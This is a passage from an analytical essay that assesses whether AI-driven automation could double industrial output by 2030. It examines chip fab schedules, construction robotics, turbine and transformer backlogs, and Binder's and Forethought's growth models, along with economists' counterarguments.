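The test chip is supposed to come from a smaller research fab in Austin, where Tesla broke ground in April 2026. SemiAnalysis expects the building to take 15 months and its equipment another six, so the fab would process its first wafers in early 2028 at the earliest. Its first EUV machine should arrive in mid-2027 and may sit in storage for months. Texas A&M University also began building a small chip laboratory about 100 miles away in April 2026, and allows almost two years for construction. The research fab's schedule has already slipped. Under an earlier plan, described in Peddie's *Tesla, SpaceX bet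 big on Terafab*, it would have made small batches of Tesla's AI5 processor by early 2027. The current plan is for only a test chip, some months later.

Terafab will use Intel's 14A process, which could save years of development. But Intel plans to start high-volume production with 14A only in the second half of 2028. To meet Musk's target, a company that has never run a leading fab would have to match Intel's schedule on a site that was bare ground in August 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *Musk rejects rumors of TSMC takeover of Terafab*, Musk has also discussed cooperation with TSMC, but says his companies will build and run the fab themselves and that TSMC could at most rent part of it.

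The first phase is also small compared with the final goal. Its $16.8 billion would not quite pay for one TSMC fab, which the company expects to cost at least $20 billion, according to Mint's *Elon Musk says TSMC could join Terafab*. Planning documents allow for up to $119 billion, enough for about six fabs. Musk wants Terafab eventually to make enough AI chips each year to draw a terawatt of power. The research firm Bernstein estimates that this would take 142 to 358 fabs, according to Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing Elon Musk's Terafab*. At $20 billion each, they would cost roughly $3–7 trillion.

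## Automating construction, repair and electricity supply

The factories that would make robots, gearboxes and machine tools are much simpler than chip fabs, but an industry that doubled every year or two would need many of them. People still do most of the fitting, connecting and repair on building sites, although machines already do most of the digging and lifting. The equipment that supplies a new factory with electricity can also take longer to arrive than the factory takes to build.

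### Building an ordinary factory

The table largely follows Binder's account of how builders put up a plain industrial building.

| Step | What machines do | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Clearing and levelling | Excavators and bulldozers shape the ground, a few of them without a driver | Plan the work and drive most of the machines |
| Foundations and buried services | Pumps deliver concrete and laser-guided screeds level it | Lay and join pipes and cables, tie steel reinforcing bars |
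| Frame | Workshops cut the steel in advance and cranes lift it | Catch, align and bolt the hanging beams |
| Walls and roof | Cranes tilt up concrete walls that builders cast flat on the floor | Guide, brace and seal the panels |
| Wiring, pipes and ducts | Factories prefabricate some sections | Route, connect and test nearly everything else |
| Equipment | Cranes and forklifts move heavy machines into place | Align, connect and start them |

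Earthmoving has come furthest towards running without people. *Bedrock Robotics' first operator-free excavator deployments take off* (Oitzman, 2026) describes excavators working with nobody in the cab on projects in Texas and Nevada. Bedrock, a start-up led by former Waymo engineers, fits them with sensors and a computer. Once a site manager has set the plan, the excavator clears earth, levels the ground and makes rough cuts for foundations. It has to react to people and trucks nearby, and it calls for human help if it gets stuck. Bedrock is only starting on more precise digging, and it has not yet got excavators, bulldozers and trucks to work together.

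In November 2025, Robotics and Automation News (2025) reported that Bedrock's excavators, then still under human supervision, had dug more than 65,000 cubic yards of earth at a 130-acre factory site and loaded it onto trucks driven by people. Spread evenly, that would cover the site about four inches deep. This shows that the machines can do real work, but not whether they dig faster or more cheaply than a skilled operator. One of the 2026 projects involves 1.2 million cubic yards, about 18 times as much, and should be a much better test.

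Other machines can also work alone. Binder mentions cranes that move steel without an operator, and autonomous excavators and pile drivers run by Built Robotics. Driverless haul trucks, already used in mines, could carry soil on large sites. But earthmoving is a small part of most projects. If it took two months of an 18-month job, doubling its speed would save one month.

Binder expects machines to take over the rest of the shell too, because the pieces are large, the work is coarse and machines supply the force. He also argues that industrial buildings suit standard designs better than houses or offices do. Companies can choose flat sites near roads or railways and repeat the same few designs, so a robot crew would encounter fewer unexpected conditions.

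No company sells a general construction robot. Binder attributes this to the lack of AI that could control one. He imagines a small demolition machine with interchangeable tools for groundwork, and a boom lift with robot arms in place of the workers' basket. Since he hasn't graded the construction tasks one by one, his conclusion is an informed guess. Even if he is right, someone still has to design these machines, make them withstand mud and rain, and manufacture them in large numbers.

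### Installation and repair

Fitting out a building and repairing its machinery are harder to automate than putting up the shell. A production robot may repeat one movement thousands of times a day, whereas repairers work on different equipment with different obstructions at each site and may never see exactly the same fault twice. To fix a leaking pump, for example, a repairer may have to work out why it leaks, reach it behind other pipes, loosen a seized bolt, and perhaps deal with a part that isn't on the drawings.

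Binder responds that much of this difficulty is mental. An AI that could do all remote work could also diagnose the leak and plan the repair, so the remaining question is whether a robot can reach it and apply enough force. People push about three times harder when they brace themselves against something firm. A robot could brace itself by clipping to a structure or clamping onto a heavy wheeled weight. He is less sure about stiff cables and work that relies on touch.

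Companies can also move difficult work out of cramped spaces and into controlled ones, where it is easier. Some factories already build whole power rooms, test them and ship them to the site as single units. Airlines and data centres often swap out a failed module and repair it later on a bench. But the owner has to keep spare modules and leave room to remove the old ones, which is much easier in a new plant than in a 40-year-old power station. Replacement also works poorly for scarce parts. A utility that loses a large transformer and has no spare could wait more than two years for another.

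Construction could expand even if robots did only some of this work, because builders whose tasks were automated could move to the rest. But the remaining work would probably be mostly wiring, pipe fitting and repair, so an experienced excavator driver, for example, would need to learn a new trade.

### AI that directs human builders

AI could help an inexperienced worker without any robots, by watching through a camera the worker wears and giving advice through an earpiece or headset. On a building site, it could tell the worker which cable goes into which terminal, spot a mistake before someone closes the wall, and make sure that the plumbers have finished before the electricians arrive.

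Forethought guesses that this kind of direction could raise physical output about tenfold, with a sixfold gain from better workers and firms and roughly another doubling as office workers move into manual jobs. The sixfold gain is based on differences between existing workers and firms. Studies of mostly manual jobs suggest that the very best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average, and top firms are about three times as productive as the average firm. These gaps show room for improvement, but they don't show that advice in an earpiece would close them. The best bricklayers may be stronger or more practised, and the best firms may own better equipment. Forethought makes some allowance for equipment but does not base its estimate on trials in which AI directed workers.

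Speed on a single site would also increase less than total output. Bedrock says large construction projects finish 20% behind schedule on average. If AI coordination removed that whole delay, the average project would take about a sixth less time. Larger savings would require more people working on the site at once. AI could make that possible where skilled workers are scarce, though many places legally restrict certain work to licensed electricians.

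The shortage of builders may be less severe than some companies suggest. Bedrock says analysts expect more than 40% of the construction workforce to retire within five years, but it also says that only 20% of workers are over 55. For both figures to be right, more than a fifth of the workforce would have to retire by about age 60.

### How short a building schedule could get

Most factories take one to two years to build. Binder thinks robot crews working day and night could reduce this to between three and six months. He cites Tesla's Shanghai factory, which took 168 days, as best practice for a large industrial plant. Tesla's human crews were already within that range, so for ordinary factories the goal is mainly to make that speed routine.

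Working around the clock would shorten construction projects a lot. A crew on a 40-hour week works less than a quarter of the available hours. Suppose a 12-month project consists of nine months of work at that pace and three months of waiting and testing. Robots working at the same speed without stopping would finish the nine months' work in just over two months. The project would still take about five months, more than half of it waiting and testing.

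Some of the waiting is physical. Concrete has to harden, though builders can use steel or ready-made concrete parts in some places. Crews then have to pressure-test pipes for leaks, check circuits before switching them on, and start machines one at a time before running them together. AI could plan these tests better and find the cause of a failure sooner, but it couldn't shorten a trial run that has to last a week. Specialised equipment can also take over a year to arrive. Builders can order it early and do other work while they wait, but only if the design is settled by then. This is another advantage of standard factories, whose designs are settled in advance.

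### The wait for power equipment

Robots would use little electricity. At Binder's estimate of about one kilowatt each, ten million would need 10 gigawatts, roughly the output of ten large nuclear reactors. Data centres use much more. The International Energy Agency expects their consumption to rise from 485 terawatt-hours in 2025 to 950 in 2030, or about 3% of world demand (*The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, 2026). But if total industrial output doubled using today's methods, the world would need twice as many steelworks, smelters and chemical plants, and industry would use about twice as much power.

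The electricity industry is used to much slower growth. The IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026) forecasts that world demand will rise by 3.6% in 2026. At that rate, demand would take almost 20 years to double.

Gas turbine suppliers are already struggling to meet demand. Siemens Energy, GE Vernova and Mitsubishi Heavy control more than 70% of production, according to Energy Central's *AI-Driven Demand for Gas Turbines Risks a New Energy Crunch*. Siemens Energy has no free production slots until its 2028 financial year, and those for 2029 and 2030 are filling quickly, according to S&P Global's *Siemens Energy lifts global gas turbine outlook on data center demand* (2026). The newsletter article *The IEA Weighs in* puts the wait for a turbine at five years.

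GE Vernova had 122 GW of orders and reservations by October, according to Zonebourse's *GE Vernova : réaction glaciale de Wall Street* (2026), and expects at least 130 GW by the end of the year (Teleborsa, *GE Vernova rivede al rialzo guidance 2026*, 2026). Turbomachinery Magazine (2026) reported in July that the company's factories were due to reach an annual rate of 20 GW in the third quarter of 2026, with targets of 24 GW for 2028 and 30 GW for 2030. If output rises steadily between those targets, the company will need until about the middle of 2031 to deliver the October orders and reservations alone.

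Some of those turbines may never reach a power station. More than half of the queue in July consisted of reservations. GE Vernova (2026) told an investor conference that customers often pay a 20–25% deposit to hold a place before they have hired a builder or arranged a fuel supply. Cancellations would shorten the wait for other customers but wouldn't increase the factories' capacity. Siemens Energy expects the world to add 110–120 GW of turbines a year. Even if they all ran non-stop, a year's additions would increase the world's electricity supply by only about 3%.

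Power stations and factories also need transformers, which raise the voltage for long-distance lines and lower it for users. In mid-2025, American buyers waited an average of 128 weeks for a large power transformer and 144 weeks for the type that connects a power station to the grid, according to Power Magazine's *Transformers in 2026*. By May 2026, waits for some high-capacity units had reached four years (pv magazine, 2026).

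Most of that time is probably spent queuing. Wood Mackenzie's *Supply shortages and an inflexible market* puts the average wait for a transformer in 2021 at around 50 weeks. Patrick Tarver, a broker, told Power Magazine that there is no shortage and that he can still deliver a standard substation transformer 12 to 14 months after the buyer approves the drawings. He blames long waits on utilities that buy only from approved suppliers. He profits from such sales, and the magazine could not easily check his claim, but his delivery time is close to the 2021 average. AI could help utilities assess unfamiliar suppliers, and standard designs would reduce custom engineering. New factories should also help. Siemens Energy plans to start making large transformers in North Carolina in early 2027, and Hitachi Energy is building a plant, due by 2028, that is expected to be the largest of its kind in the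 United States.

A finished power station may still have to wait for a grid connection. American plants that started up in the first half of 2026 had applied for a connection a median of 4.8 years earlier, down from 5.5 years for those that started up in 2025, according to Interconnection.fyi's *Queues Are Healing* (2026). These figures include construction time and exclude abandoned projects. The IEA said in 2025 that new transmission lines take four to eight years in advanced economies, partly because of planning disputes. Countries with faster approvals and their own equipment makers could move considerably faster.

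### Why electricity is slow to expand

Power stations are expensive to build relative to the revenue they earn. Energy Central puts the cost of an efficient new gas plant at nearly $2,800 per kilowatt of capacity, about three times the 2021 figure. If a plant ran 85% of the time and earned five cents per kilowatt-hour after fuel costs, it would recover that cost in about seven and a half years. On the earlier assumptions, a robot that was slow and often out of action could pay for itself in five months. Doubling an economy quickly would therefore require putting a large share of investment into power, where returns would be much slower.

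The power system also has less slack than a factory. A factory that runs one shift can add two more and produce far more with the same machines. Power stations and lines already operate day and night, and much of their spare capacity is reserved for breakdowns and peak demand. Batteries and customers who agree to use less power at peak times can free some of it. The IEA thinks AI could also help by monitoring equipment and making better use of existing lines. Together, these measures could power many new factories, but not enough to double a country's industry.

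Some data centre developers are trying to avoid the grid by burning gas on site. They have proposed 70 GW of such capacity, but only 5.6 GW is under construction, according to *The IEA Weighs in*. They still need turbines or engines, and the IEA calculates that such a data centre has to install 30–70% extra capacity to keep the power on when a generator fails or demand jumps.

Nuclear power is attracting interest for the same reason. Data centre operators have signed conditional agreements to buy power from 45 GW of small modular reactors, up from 25 GW at the end of 2024, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* (2026). These agreements take effect only if developers build the reactors, so they are better evidence of demand than of the nuclear supply available by 2030.

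Solar panels avoid the turbine queue, and a factory with its own solar farm could also avoid the wait for a grid connection. But panels in a sunny place produce about a quarter of their maximum output on average, so a constant supply of 1 GW would take around 4 GW of panels. A 14-hour night would take 14 gigawatt-hours of storage, three and a half times what a typical four-hour, 1 GW battery holds, and a cloudy week would take much more. The factory could skip the batteries and run only in daylight, but its machines would then produce less than half as much as they would running constantly.

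## How fast a fully automated economy could copy itself

The growth of an economy that built all its own machines would depend on how quickly its factories, mines, robots and power stations could together produce a second set. A robot might earn back its price within months, but the economy would also need the power station that supplies it, which would take years to do so. Economists call the fastest possible rate the maximum, or von Neumann, growth rate, after the mathematician John von Neumann, who worked out how to calculate it. Binder calculates that a fully automated economy using American production methods would double about once a year. Today's economy would need several years to reach that pace.

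### From one machine to a whole economy

In a simple model, an economy has one kind of machine, which makes copies of itself. Once materials and energy are paid for, every 100 machines produce new ones at a rate of 90 a year, while 10 a year wear out. If new machines start work at once, the stock grows at a rate of 0.8 a year. The doubling time is the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69, divided by the growth rate, which gives 0.87 years, or about ten months. Because new machines help to make more, the stock multiplies by 2.2 in a year instead of 1.8.

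To grow as fast as possible, an economy needs the right mix of industries. Now suppose that each new machine requires half a ton of steel. A machine in a steelworks makes one ton a year, a machine in a workshop makes one new machine a year, and a tenth of all machines still wear out each year. With 50 machines in steelworks and 100 in workshops, the economy makes 50 tons of steel, enough for the 100 new machines the workshops can build. After 15 machines wear out, it has 85 more than the 150 it started with, a growth rate of 0.57 a year. With 75 machines in each place, half the steel would go unused and the rate would be only 0.40.

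The same reasoning works for hundreds of industries, with one equation for the whole economy:

(I − A − D)x = gBx

The vector x lists the yearly output of every industry. For each unit of output, A gives the goods an industry uses up, D the goods it needs to replace worn-out equipment, and B the buildings and machines it must own. I is the identity matrix, which leaves x unchanged. The left side is what remains of each good after inputs and replacements, and the right side is the new capital all industries need to grow at the rate g. The maximum growth rate is the largest g for which the two sides can match with no industry producing a negative amount, and the corresponding x is the mix of output that achieves it.

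The numbers for A, such as how many cents' worth of steel go into a dollar's worth of cars, come from input-output tables, a method the economist Wassily Leontief developed in the 1930s. In 1945 he used his tables to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and Binder says he came within a couple of percentage points. That is good evidence that the inputs industries use per dollar of output stay fairly stable over five years of ordinary growth, but weaker evidence about an economy like Binder's fastest-growing mix, where machinery's share of output is 16 times what it is now.

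### Binder's growth rates

In the first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), Binder applies this equation to 398 American industries, using 2017 tables. He counts about $27 trillion of private buildings and equipment, plus about $7 trillion of roads, water systems and public power plants that industry depends on. He then replaces workers with two new industries, one that makes robots and one that runs data centres. The table gives his annual growth rates, with doubling times in brackets.

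| How plants run | Free labour | Robots and computing at his central cost | Both ten times as expensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| As they do now | 0.61 (14 months) | 0.56 (15 months) | 0.33 (25 months) |
| At full capacity within current shifts | 0.77 (11 months) | 0.72 (12 months) | 0.42 (20 months) |
| Round the clock, with stops for maintenance | 0.85 (10 months) | 0.79 (11 months) | 0.46 (18 months) |
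| Every hour of the year, without stops | 1.38 (6 months) | 1.26 (7 months) | 0.69 (12 months) |

Binder expects an economy run by robots to fall between the last two rows, since machines would still have to cool down and cutting tools would still wear out. If equipment wore out in proportion to its use, the rates for round-the-clock work would be about 2.5 percentage points lower, which hardly changes the doubling time.

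Replacing workers costs so little in this model because, in the fastest-growing mix, robots make up only 1.4% of output and data centres 0.5%. Construction makes up almost 20%, compared with under 5% today, and machinery 17%, up from about 1%. But Binder's figures describe an economy that already has much better robots than the humanoids in the Chinese bearing plant. He assumes that a $30,000 robot works nearly all the time at human speed and so replaces about four full-time employees, whereas each of those humanoids did only about a fifth of one full-time job. At the same price, they would cost 20 times as much per unit of work as he assumes, twice the handicap in the last column.

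Other rich countries give results similar to those for the United States. Using coarser data for 18 rich countries, Binder gets growth rates with free labour of 0.39 for Germany, 0.50 for Japan, 0.54 for the United States and 0.68 for France, which imply doubling times of between one and two years. He could not find reliable data for China, but expects a somewhat higher rate there because Chinese industry uses more labour and less machinery.

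Binder has capital data for only about 70 broad groups of industries, so each of the 398 industries is assigned its group's average. That average can hide an industry that needs unusually expensive or slow-to-build equipment, and this may be true of advanced chipmaking. The growth rate is therefore more reliable for the economy as a whole than for any one product it needs.

### Ore and fuel

Rapid growth would use up the best mines first. Nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use, so doubling the world's stock of buildings and machines would require mining about as much copper as people have mined in all of history. The poorest ore in use would then contain about 0.37% copper, down from 0.5% today, and miners would have to dig and crush more rock for each ton of metal. In an economy ten times as large, the grade would fall to about 0.15%, close to the level of about 0.1% at which copper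 no longer forms separate grains and could take hundreds of times as much energy to extract.

This would slow growth only slightly for the first few doublings. Binder estimates that mines for copper, nickel, lead and zinc would need two to three times as much equipment per ton, and those for iron and most other ores about one and a half times as much. These increases would lower the growth rate by only about 0.02, because metal mining is a small part of the economy. Aluminium could also replace copper in most wiring. An aluminium cable that carries the same current is thicker but weighs half as much.

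Oil is a more serious limit. People have already extracted about half of what is recoverable, and building up four times today's capital would use most of the rest. If oil and gas needed five times as much equipment to extract, the round-the-clock rate would fall from 0.79 to 0.58. At the prices Binder expects for 2030, switching to nuclear electricity would give a rate of 0.50, and switching to solar panels with four hours of batteries would give 0.45. Those rates mean doubling about every 17 or 18 months. Binder accepts that the solar figure is too favourable, because four hours of storage is not enough.

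### Time spent waiting for new factories

A factory under construction uses up steel and machinery but produces nothing. This delay matters little to investors in today's economy, because at 5% interest a two-year wait adds only about 10% to the price of the capital. In an economy that doubles every ten months, the same materials could have more than quadrupled in two years if they had gone into something that started producing immediately.

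If each new machine in the one-machine economy takes half a year to start work, the machines that come into use today were made six months ago, when the economy was smaller. The growth rate then has to satisfy g = 0.9e^(−0.5g) − 0.1, which gives about 0.58 instead of 0.8. The doubling time rises from ten months to over fourteen, and a full year's delay would raise it to about eighteen. Binder's model of 398 industries gives the same 0.58 when all buildings and equipment arrive half a year late.

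Builders use materials throughout construction, so the average delay between using them and finishing the factory is about half the construction time. A factory that takes six months to build ties up its capital for about three months on average. For his main estimate, Binder assumes an average delay of six months for structures and one month for equipment. The six-month delay corresponds to factories that take a year to build, which is already normal for quick projects.

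### How much the owners consume

The calculation so far assumes the economy reinvests everything it makes. According to Binder, people today consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces things that have worn out. Investing so little in growth makes sense when there are no extra workers to staff extra factories. If robots could staff them, investment would earn much higher returns, and Binder expects owners would reinvest much more. He estimates that an economy that reinvested half its output would double every 20 months, as would the flow of goods to consumers.

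Economists often use Frank Ramsey's rule to estimate how much people would choose to save. It sets the growth rate at (g − ρ)/θ, where g is the maximum growth rate, ρ measures how heavily people discount the future, and θ measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. Estimates of θ run from about 1 to 2. If ρ is 0.1 and θ is 1.5, a maximum rate of 0.59 gives an actual rate of about 0.33. The next table applies these adjustments cumulatively.

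| Adjustment | Plants run as now | Plants run round the clock |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.61 (14 months) | 0.85 (10 months) |
| Cost of robots and computing | 0.56 (15 months) | 0.79 (11 months) |
| Mining and fuel need twice the capital | 0.51 (16 months) | 0.70 (12 months) |
| Delays in construction and delivery | 0.45 (18 months) | 0.59 (14 months) |
| Some output goes to consumers | 0.23 (3 years) | 0.32 (just over 2 years) |

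Consumption slows growth more than ore, fuel and construction delays combined, and it is the hardest to predict, because it depends on who owns the machines and what they want. Binder thinks competition would push owners towards reinvestment. If two countries start out equal and each could grow at 0.8 a year, but one consumes half its output and the other consumes nothing, the second would produce more than twice as much as the first after two years. Binder argues in Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth?* (2026), an interview by Fin Moorhouse, that this makes a choice to grow slowly unstable. The argument is strongest for states that fear each other, since a family that owned shares in a robot factory would be under much less pressure to live frugally.

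### If production methods changed

Factories without human workers would not need canteens, payroll departments or driver's cabs. Binder removed from the tables everything needed only for human workers, mostly office space. He also assumed that AI would eliminate regulatory delays and match the fastest construction speeds demonstrated so far. With plants running round the clock, the growth rate is then 0.88 per year, which means doubling in just over nine months.

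Other changes could raise the rate further, but they are less certain. The best tenth of plants in a typical industry get at least 50% more output from the same inputs than the average plant, and Binder assumes that better management could close about a third of that gap. Owners would also buy cheaper, less durable equipment. A machine built to last 30 years makes little sense in an economy that doubles every year, because the economy would be about a billion times larger by the time the machine wore out. Since robots would be much cheaper than people, firms could also return to methods that use more labour and less machinery. With all these changes, the rate reaches about 1.3.

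The maximum growth rate of American industry, assuming free labour, fell by more than half between 1947 and 2017 because firms replaced workers with expensive machines. If an automated economy could choose the cheapest method from any of five years in that period for each of 97 comparable products, and made the other changes too, the rate would rise to between 1.7 and 1.8 a year. Binder's central range for altered methods is 1 to 2 a year, or a doubling every four to eight months.

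This range is much less certain than the yearly doubling. It relies on flimsy factories that nobody has built, and robots running a 1947 steel mill would have to be able to do the jobs people did there. Delays also matter more as growth speeds up. In the one-machine economy, doubling each machine's output raises the growth rate from 0.8 to 1.7 if new machines start work at once, but only from 0.58 to about 1.0 if they take half a year to start.

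### Why the start would be slower

An economy can grow at the maximum rate only if it already has the right mix of industries. The United States has far too many shops and offices for that mix, and far too few machine-tool makers. Binder first uses a very simple model to estimate how long the first doubling would take.

Investors put a fixed share s of the existing economy's yearly output Y into a new automated sector, which starts with no capital. The sector reinvests everything it makes and grows at the rate g, so its capital K changes each year by gK + sY. After t years it has

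K = (sY/g)(e^(gt) − 1)

Total output has doubled when the new sector produces as much as the old economy. If it takes v dollars of capital to produce a dollar of output a year, that happens when K = vY. Putting this into the formula and solving for t gives

t = (1/g) ln(1 + gv/s)

About 13% of American output now goes into structures, equipment and housing. With g at 0.6 and v at 3, diverting all of that to the automated sector would double total output in 4.5 years, and diverting only 0.1% of output would double it in 12.5 years. Binder gives about five years and about twelve. The share invested matters less than the growth rate because the new sector soon grows mostly from its own output. Halving the investment from 13% to 6.5% delays the doubling by about a year, while halving the growth rate delays it by almost two and a half years.

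Two of the assumptions affect the doubling time in opposite directions. If the whole 13% went to robots, nobody would replace the old economy's worn-out trucks and roofs, so its output would shrink. On the other hand, a sector that grows at 0.6 a year by reinvesting its output must produce at least 0.6 dollars a year for each dollar of capital. That makes v at most 1.7 for the new sector, and the doubling would then take about 3.6 years.

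Binder's more detailed model follows 71 industries, with a planner choosing where to invest. Each industry can produce only as much as its existing plant allows, and consumers keep getting at least what they get today. Machinery and metals double within months, because the country makes so little of them compared with what rapid growth requires. Electricity is the slowest of the important industries, since it is already large and its plants are expensive. It takes 4.3 years to double if plants run as they do now and 2.4 years if they run round the clock. Growth then speeds up, and in the round-the-clock case the second doubling takes another 1.4 years and the third 1.1.

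The 2.4-year figure assumes that new plants start work immediately and that owners reinvest as much as they usefully can. The next table relaxes both assumptions but still assumes that plants run round the clock.

| Largest share of output invested | Delay before new capital works | Electricity doubles after | Electricity quadruples after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | None | 2.6 years | 4.5 years |
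| 50% | Six months | 4.3 years | 6.6 years |
| 50% | One year | 5.8 years | 8.4 years |
| 30%, close to today's share | Six months | 5.3 years | 8.5 years |
| 30%, close to today's share | One year | 6.7 years | Over 10 years |

Binder considers four to five years the most plausible range for the first doubling, about the time left before the end of 2030. Investing more than 70% of output would not shorten it, because the industries that make capital goods can't expand any faster. Tearing down shops and offices for their materials would shorten it by a few months at most.

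Even four to five years may be too short. The model treats machinery as a single industry, so any machinery maker's capacity can serve power stations. But a tractor factory can't make gas turbines, and the companies that do make them already have years of orders to fill. A wartime effort could expand their output much faster than they plan, but it would first have to build turbine and transformer factories, and the model has no separate step for that. The model also assumes every industry can use robots from the first day, though Binder points out that the economy may have shifted towards automation before AGI arrives, which would shorten the transition.

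### Forethought's three stages

Forethought estimates a similar speed for robots using rougher methods. The first starts from the value American manufacturers added in 2022, which was a little under half the value of their physical capital. At that rate, they could reproduce the capital in about two years. Forethought shortens this to a year or less by assuming that factories run day and night and that AI improves their management.

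The other approach starts from a robot that costs $100,000 and does $240,000 worth of work a year, so it would pay for itself in five months. But the robot's price covers only a small part of the cost of the factory that made it, which the factory's owner expects to spread over many years. Robots that doubled every few months would need new factories just as often. Forethought therefore raises the doubling time to one or two years, then lowers it to about one year because AI would also replace the engineers and managers whose salaries are part of the robot's price.

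The agreement with Binder provides less confirmation than two independent estimates would, because Forethought credits him and a colleague with suggesting the first approach, and both estimates rely on American data about the value of capital. Forethought also puts less weight on its second approach and describes the piece as a rough research note. The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double.

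In Forethought's account, unlike Binder's main model, technology improves as production grows. Forethought expects the number of robots to double one to five times before robots become so much cheaper to make that their growth rate doubles. If the first doubling took a year and the rate doubled after every three doublings, the first three would take three years, the next three 18 months and the three after that nine months. For the last stage, in which tiny machines do the building, Forethought takes a doubling time of days or weeks as the limit, because rat populations can double in about six weeks and fruit fly populations in days. These animals show that physics allows things with brains to copy themselves quickly, but they give very little evidence about whether engineers could design a machine that copies itself as fast and can also build a steelworks.

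The two accounts differ most about early growth. Forethought's forum version says that the tenfold gain from AI-directed workers could come "within a few years". In Binder's model, even with full automation, no construction delays and plants running day and night, electricity takes almost five years to grow eightfold. Better-directed workers could waste less and get more from each machine, but they could hardly make ten times as much steel and aluminium without much more power. Forethought's tenfold gain is better read as an estimate of how much more people could do if the supply of materials and energy kept up.

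### What the calculation takes for granted

All these growth rates assume that machines can already do every job in the supply chain at a reasonable cost, and that researchers have finished developing them. Vasco Grilo, who reposted Moorhouse's interview on the Effective Altruism Forum, reasonably thinks Binder's work shows that an industrial explosion is possible but gives little evidence of how likely it is. Someone who gave full automation by 2035 a 20% chance would learn from Binder what could happen if it occurred, but would have little reason to change the 20%. The only reason might be that anyone who solved the remaining problems could profit from an economy able to double every year or two.

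Economists who accept the premise of full automation mostly agree that it would speed up growth. Trammell and Korinek find that, in a wide range of models, automating production alone would raise growth dramatically, because machines could make more machines. Automating research would speed up the change but might not be enough to cause it. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI* likewise treats accelerating growth as a robust result of standard theory once machines replace all labour, but cautions that other bottlenecks may limit it.

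The very low forecasts do not assume full automation. Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate in economics, estimated in 2024 that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next decade. Aghion and Bunel changed some of his inputs and got 0.7. Over ten years, those rates would raise productivity by roughly 1% and 7%. Binder replies that Acemoglu essentially assumed AI would stay at its 2023 abilities. That criticism looks stronger after three years of rapid progress, but Acemoglu's estimate could still be roughly right for the decade if firms are slow to use the new systems. It does not cover what would happen if machines could do everything. In Binder's view, people who forecast slow growth are in effect predicting that full automation won't happen, and he concedes that they may be right.

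### Weak links

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, takes rapid progress in AI seriously but still expects slow growth for some time. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), he argues that production is like a chain, limited by the tasks that improve slowest. For example, a computer can invert a matrix in an instant, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) bases the conclusion in its title on his work.

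Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, turn the idea into a formula. Output Y depends on the amounts Yᵢ of many tasks:

Y = (Σ Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. Jones and Tonetti set it below 1, so no amount of one task can fully replace another. If σ is 0.5, all tasks matter equally, and machines do some tasks in unlimited quantity while people do the rest as before, the formula multiplies output by 1 divided by the share of tasks people still do. In an example Jones uses, unlimited software would raise output by only about 2%, because software makes up about 2% of the American economy. Perfectly automating half of all tasks would double output once, automating 95% would raise it twentyfold, and automating 99% would raise it a hundredfold.

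Weak links therefore imply small gains for a long time and enormous ones near full automation, which is compatible with Binder's result. The dispute is mostly about how soon full automation comes. If automation continues at its historical pace, Jones and Tonetti expect growth to reach only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy behaved like the computer industry, incomes in their model would become infinite around 2060. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) notes that growth in this fastest scenario reaches 13% a year by 2040, a doubling about every six years. Bayesian Investor expects at least 30% by then because he thinks automation will come sooner.

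The dates deserve little confidence. To measure past automation, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT which tasks firms had automated in each period, a step they call "heroic". In their January draft, they estimated that machines had improved at least five percentage points a year faster than people, but by March they had lowered the figure to three. Their finding that automating new tasks raised productivity much more than improving existing machines seems more reliable. If American firms had automated no new tasks after 1950, the country would have missed 87% of its later productivity growth, even if existing machines had kept improving.

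Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, points to three things the model leaves out. Companies would aim their research at whichever tasks held them back, whereas in the model new ideas help all tasks equally. AI could work on improving AI, and a firm could add digital workers far faster than a population grows. All three would bring the explosion forward, but Coey says he has not modeled by how much.

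Jones and Binder also measure different things. Jones measures income, which includes haircuts, nursing and everything else people pay for, while Binder measures physical output. If people insisted on human nurses, nursing could hold back measured income for decades while the production of steel and machines doubled every year. Only weak links in making machines, materials and energy can stop Binder's economy from growing.

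### The last tasks

Some of those links may well remain. In one path in Jones and Tonetti's January draft, people keep a small set of tasks forever, and growth eventually falls to the slow rate at which people get better at them. Binder answers that workers released from other jobs could take over the remaining ones, which would postpone this limit but not remove it. If people kept all the manual installation and repair, about 6% of labour by his count, industry could grow about 17-fold, or four doublings, before it ran out of workers. AI could learn much of the remaining work in that time.

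This reply assumes that the released workers can do the remaining jobs. The first doubling would need about twice as many repairers, and training that many in a year or two would be difficult, even with AI to guide the beginners. Scattered tasks, like the one in Lee's Chilean mine, are even harder to staff, because firms would have to keep people within reach of every site.

### Who would buy the output

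Demand would not limit the first few doublings of the economy. A reader of Binder's series asked who would buy a new car every other day, arguing that as long as people are in control, the economy can grow only as fast as they want more things. But according to Binder, giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, which is more than three doublings. States in an arms race could also absorb almost any amount of output.

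People may not be able to afford what they want, however. Another reader pointed out that robots would push down wages while the boom drove up the price of energy and raw materials. People who lived on their wages might then buy less, and high interest rates would make their debts harder to refinance. Early on, investors could take the place of consumers, because most of the output would be machinery and factories that other firms wanted. Binder even expects factories to hire more people for a while. But private investors would keep building only if they expected someone to buy the final products, or if they valued industrial capacity for its own sake. Growth past the first few doublings would then depend on how widely people shared the income from the machines, or on how much governments wanted the capacity.

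## Working back from the end of 2030

For electricity output to double by 31 December 2030, full automation would have to begin by about August 2028. This assumes the fastest case in Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2*, where plants run round the clock, new ones start work as soon as investors pay for them, and electricity output doubles in 2.4 years. In most of his other cases, automation would have had to begin already. The next table shows start dates counted back from the deadline, with plants running round the clock in every row.

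| Largest share of output invested | Delay before new capital works | Years to double electricity | Latest start |
|---|---|---|---|
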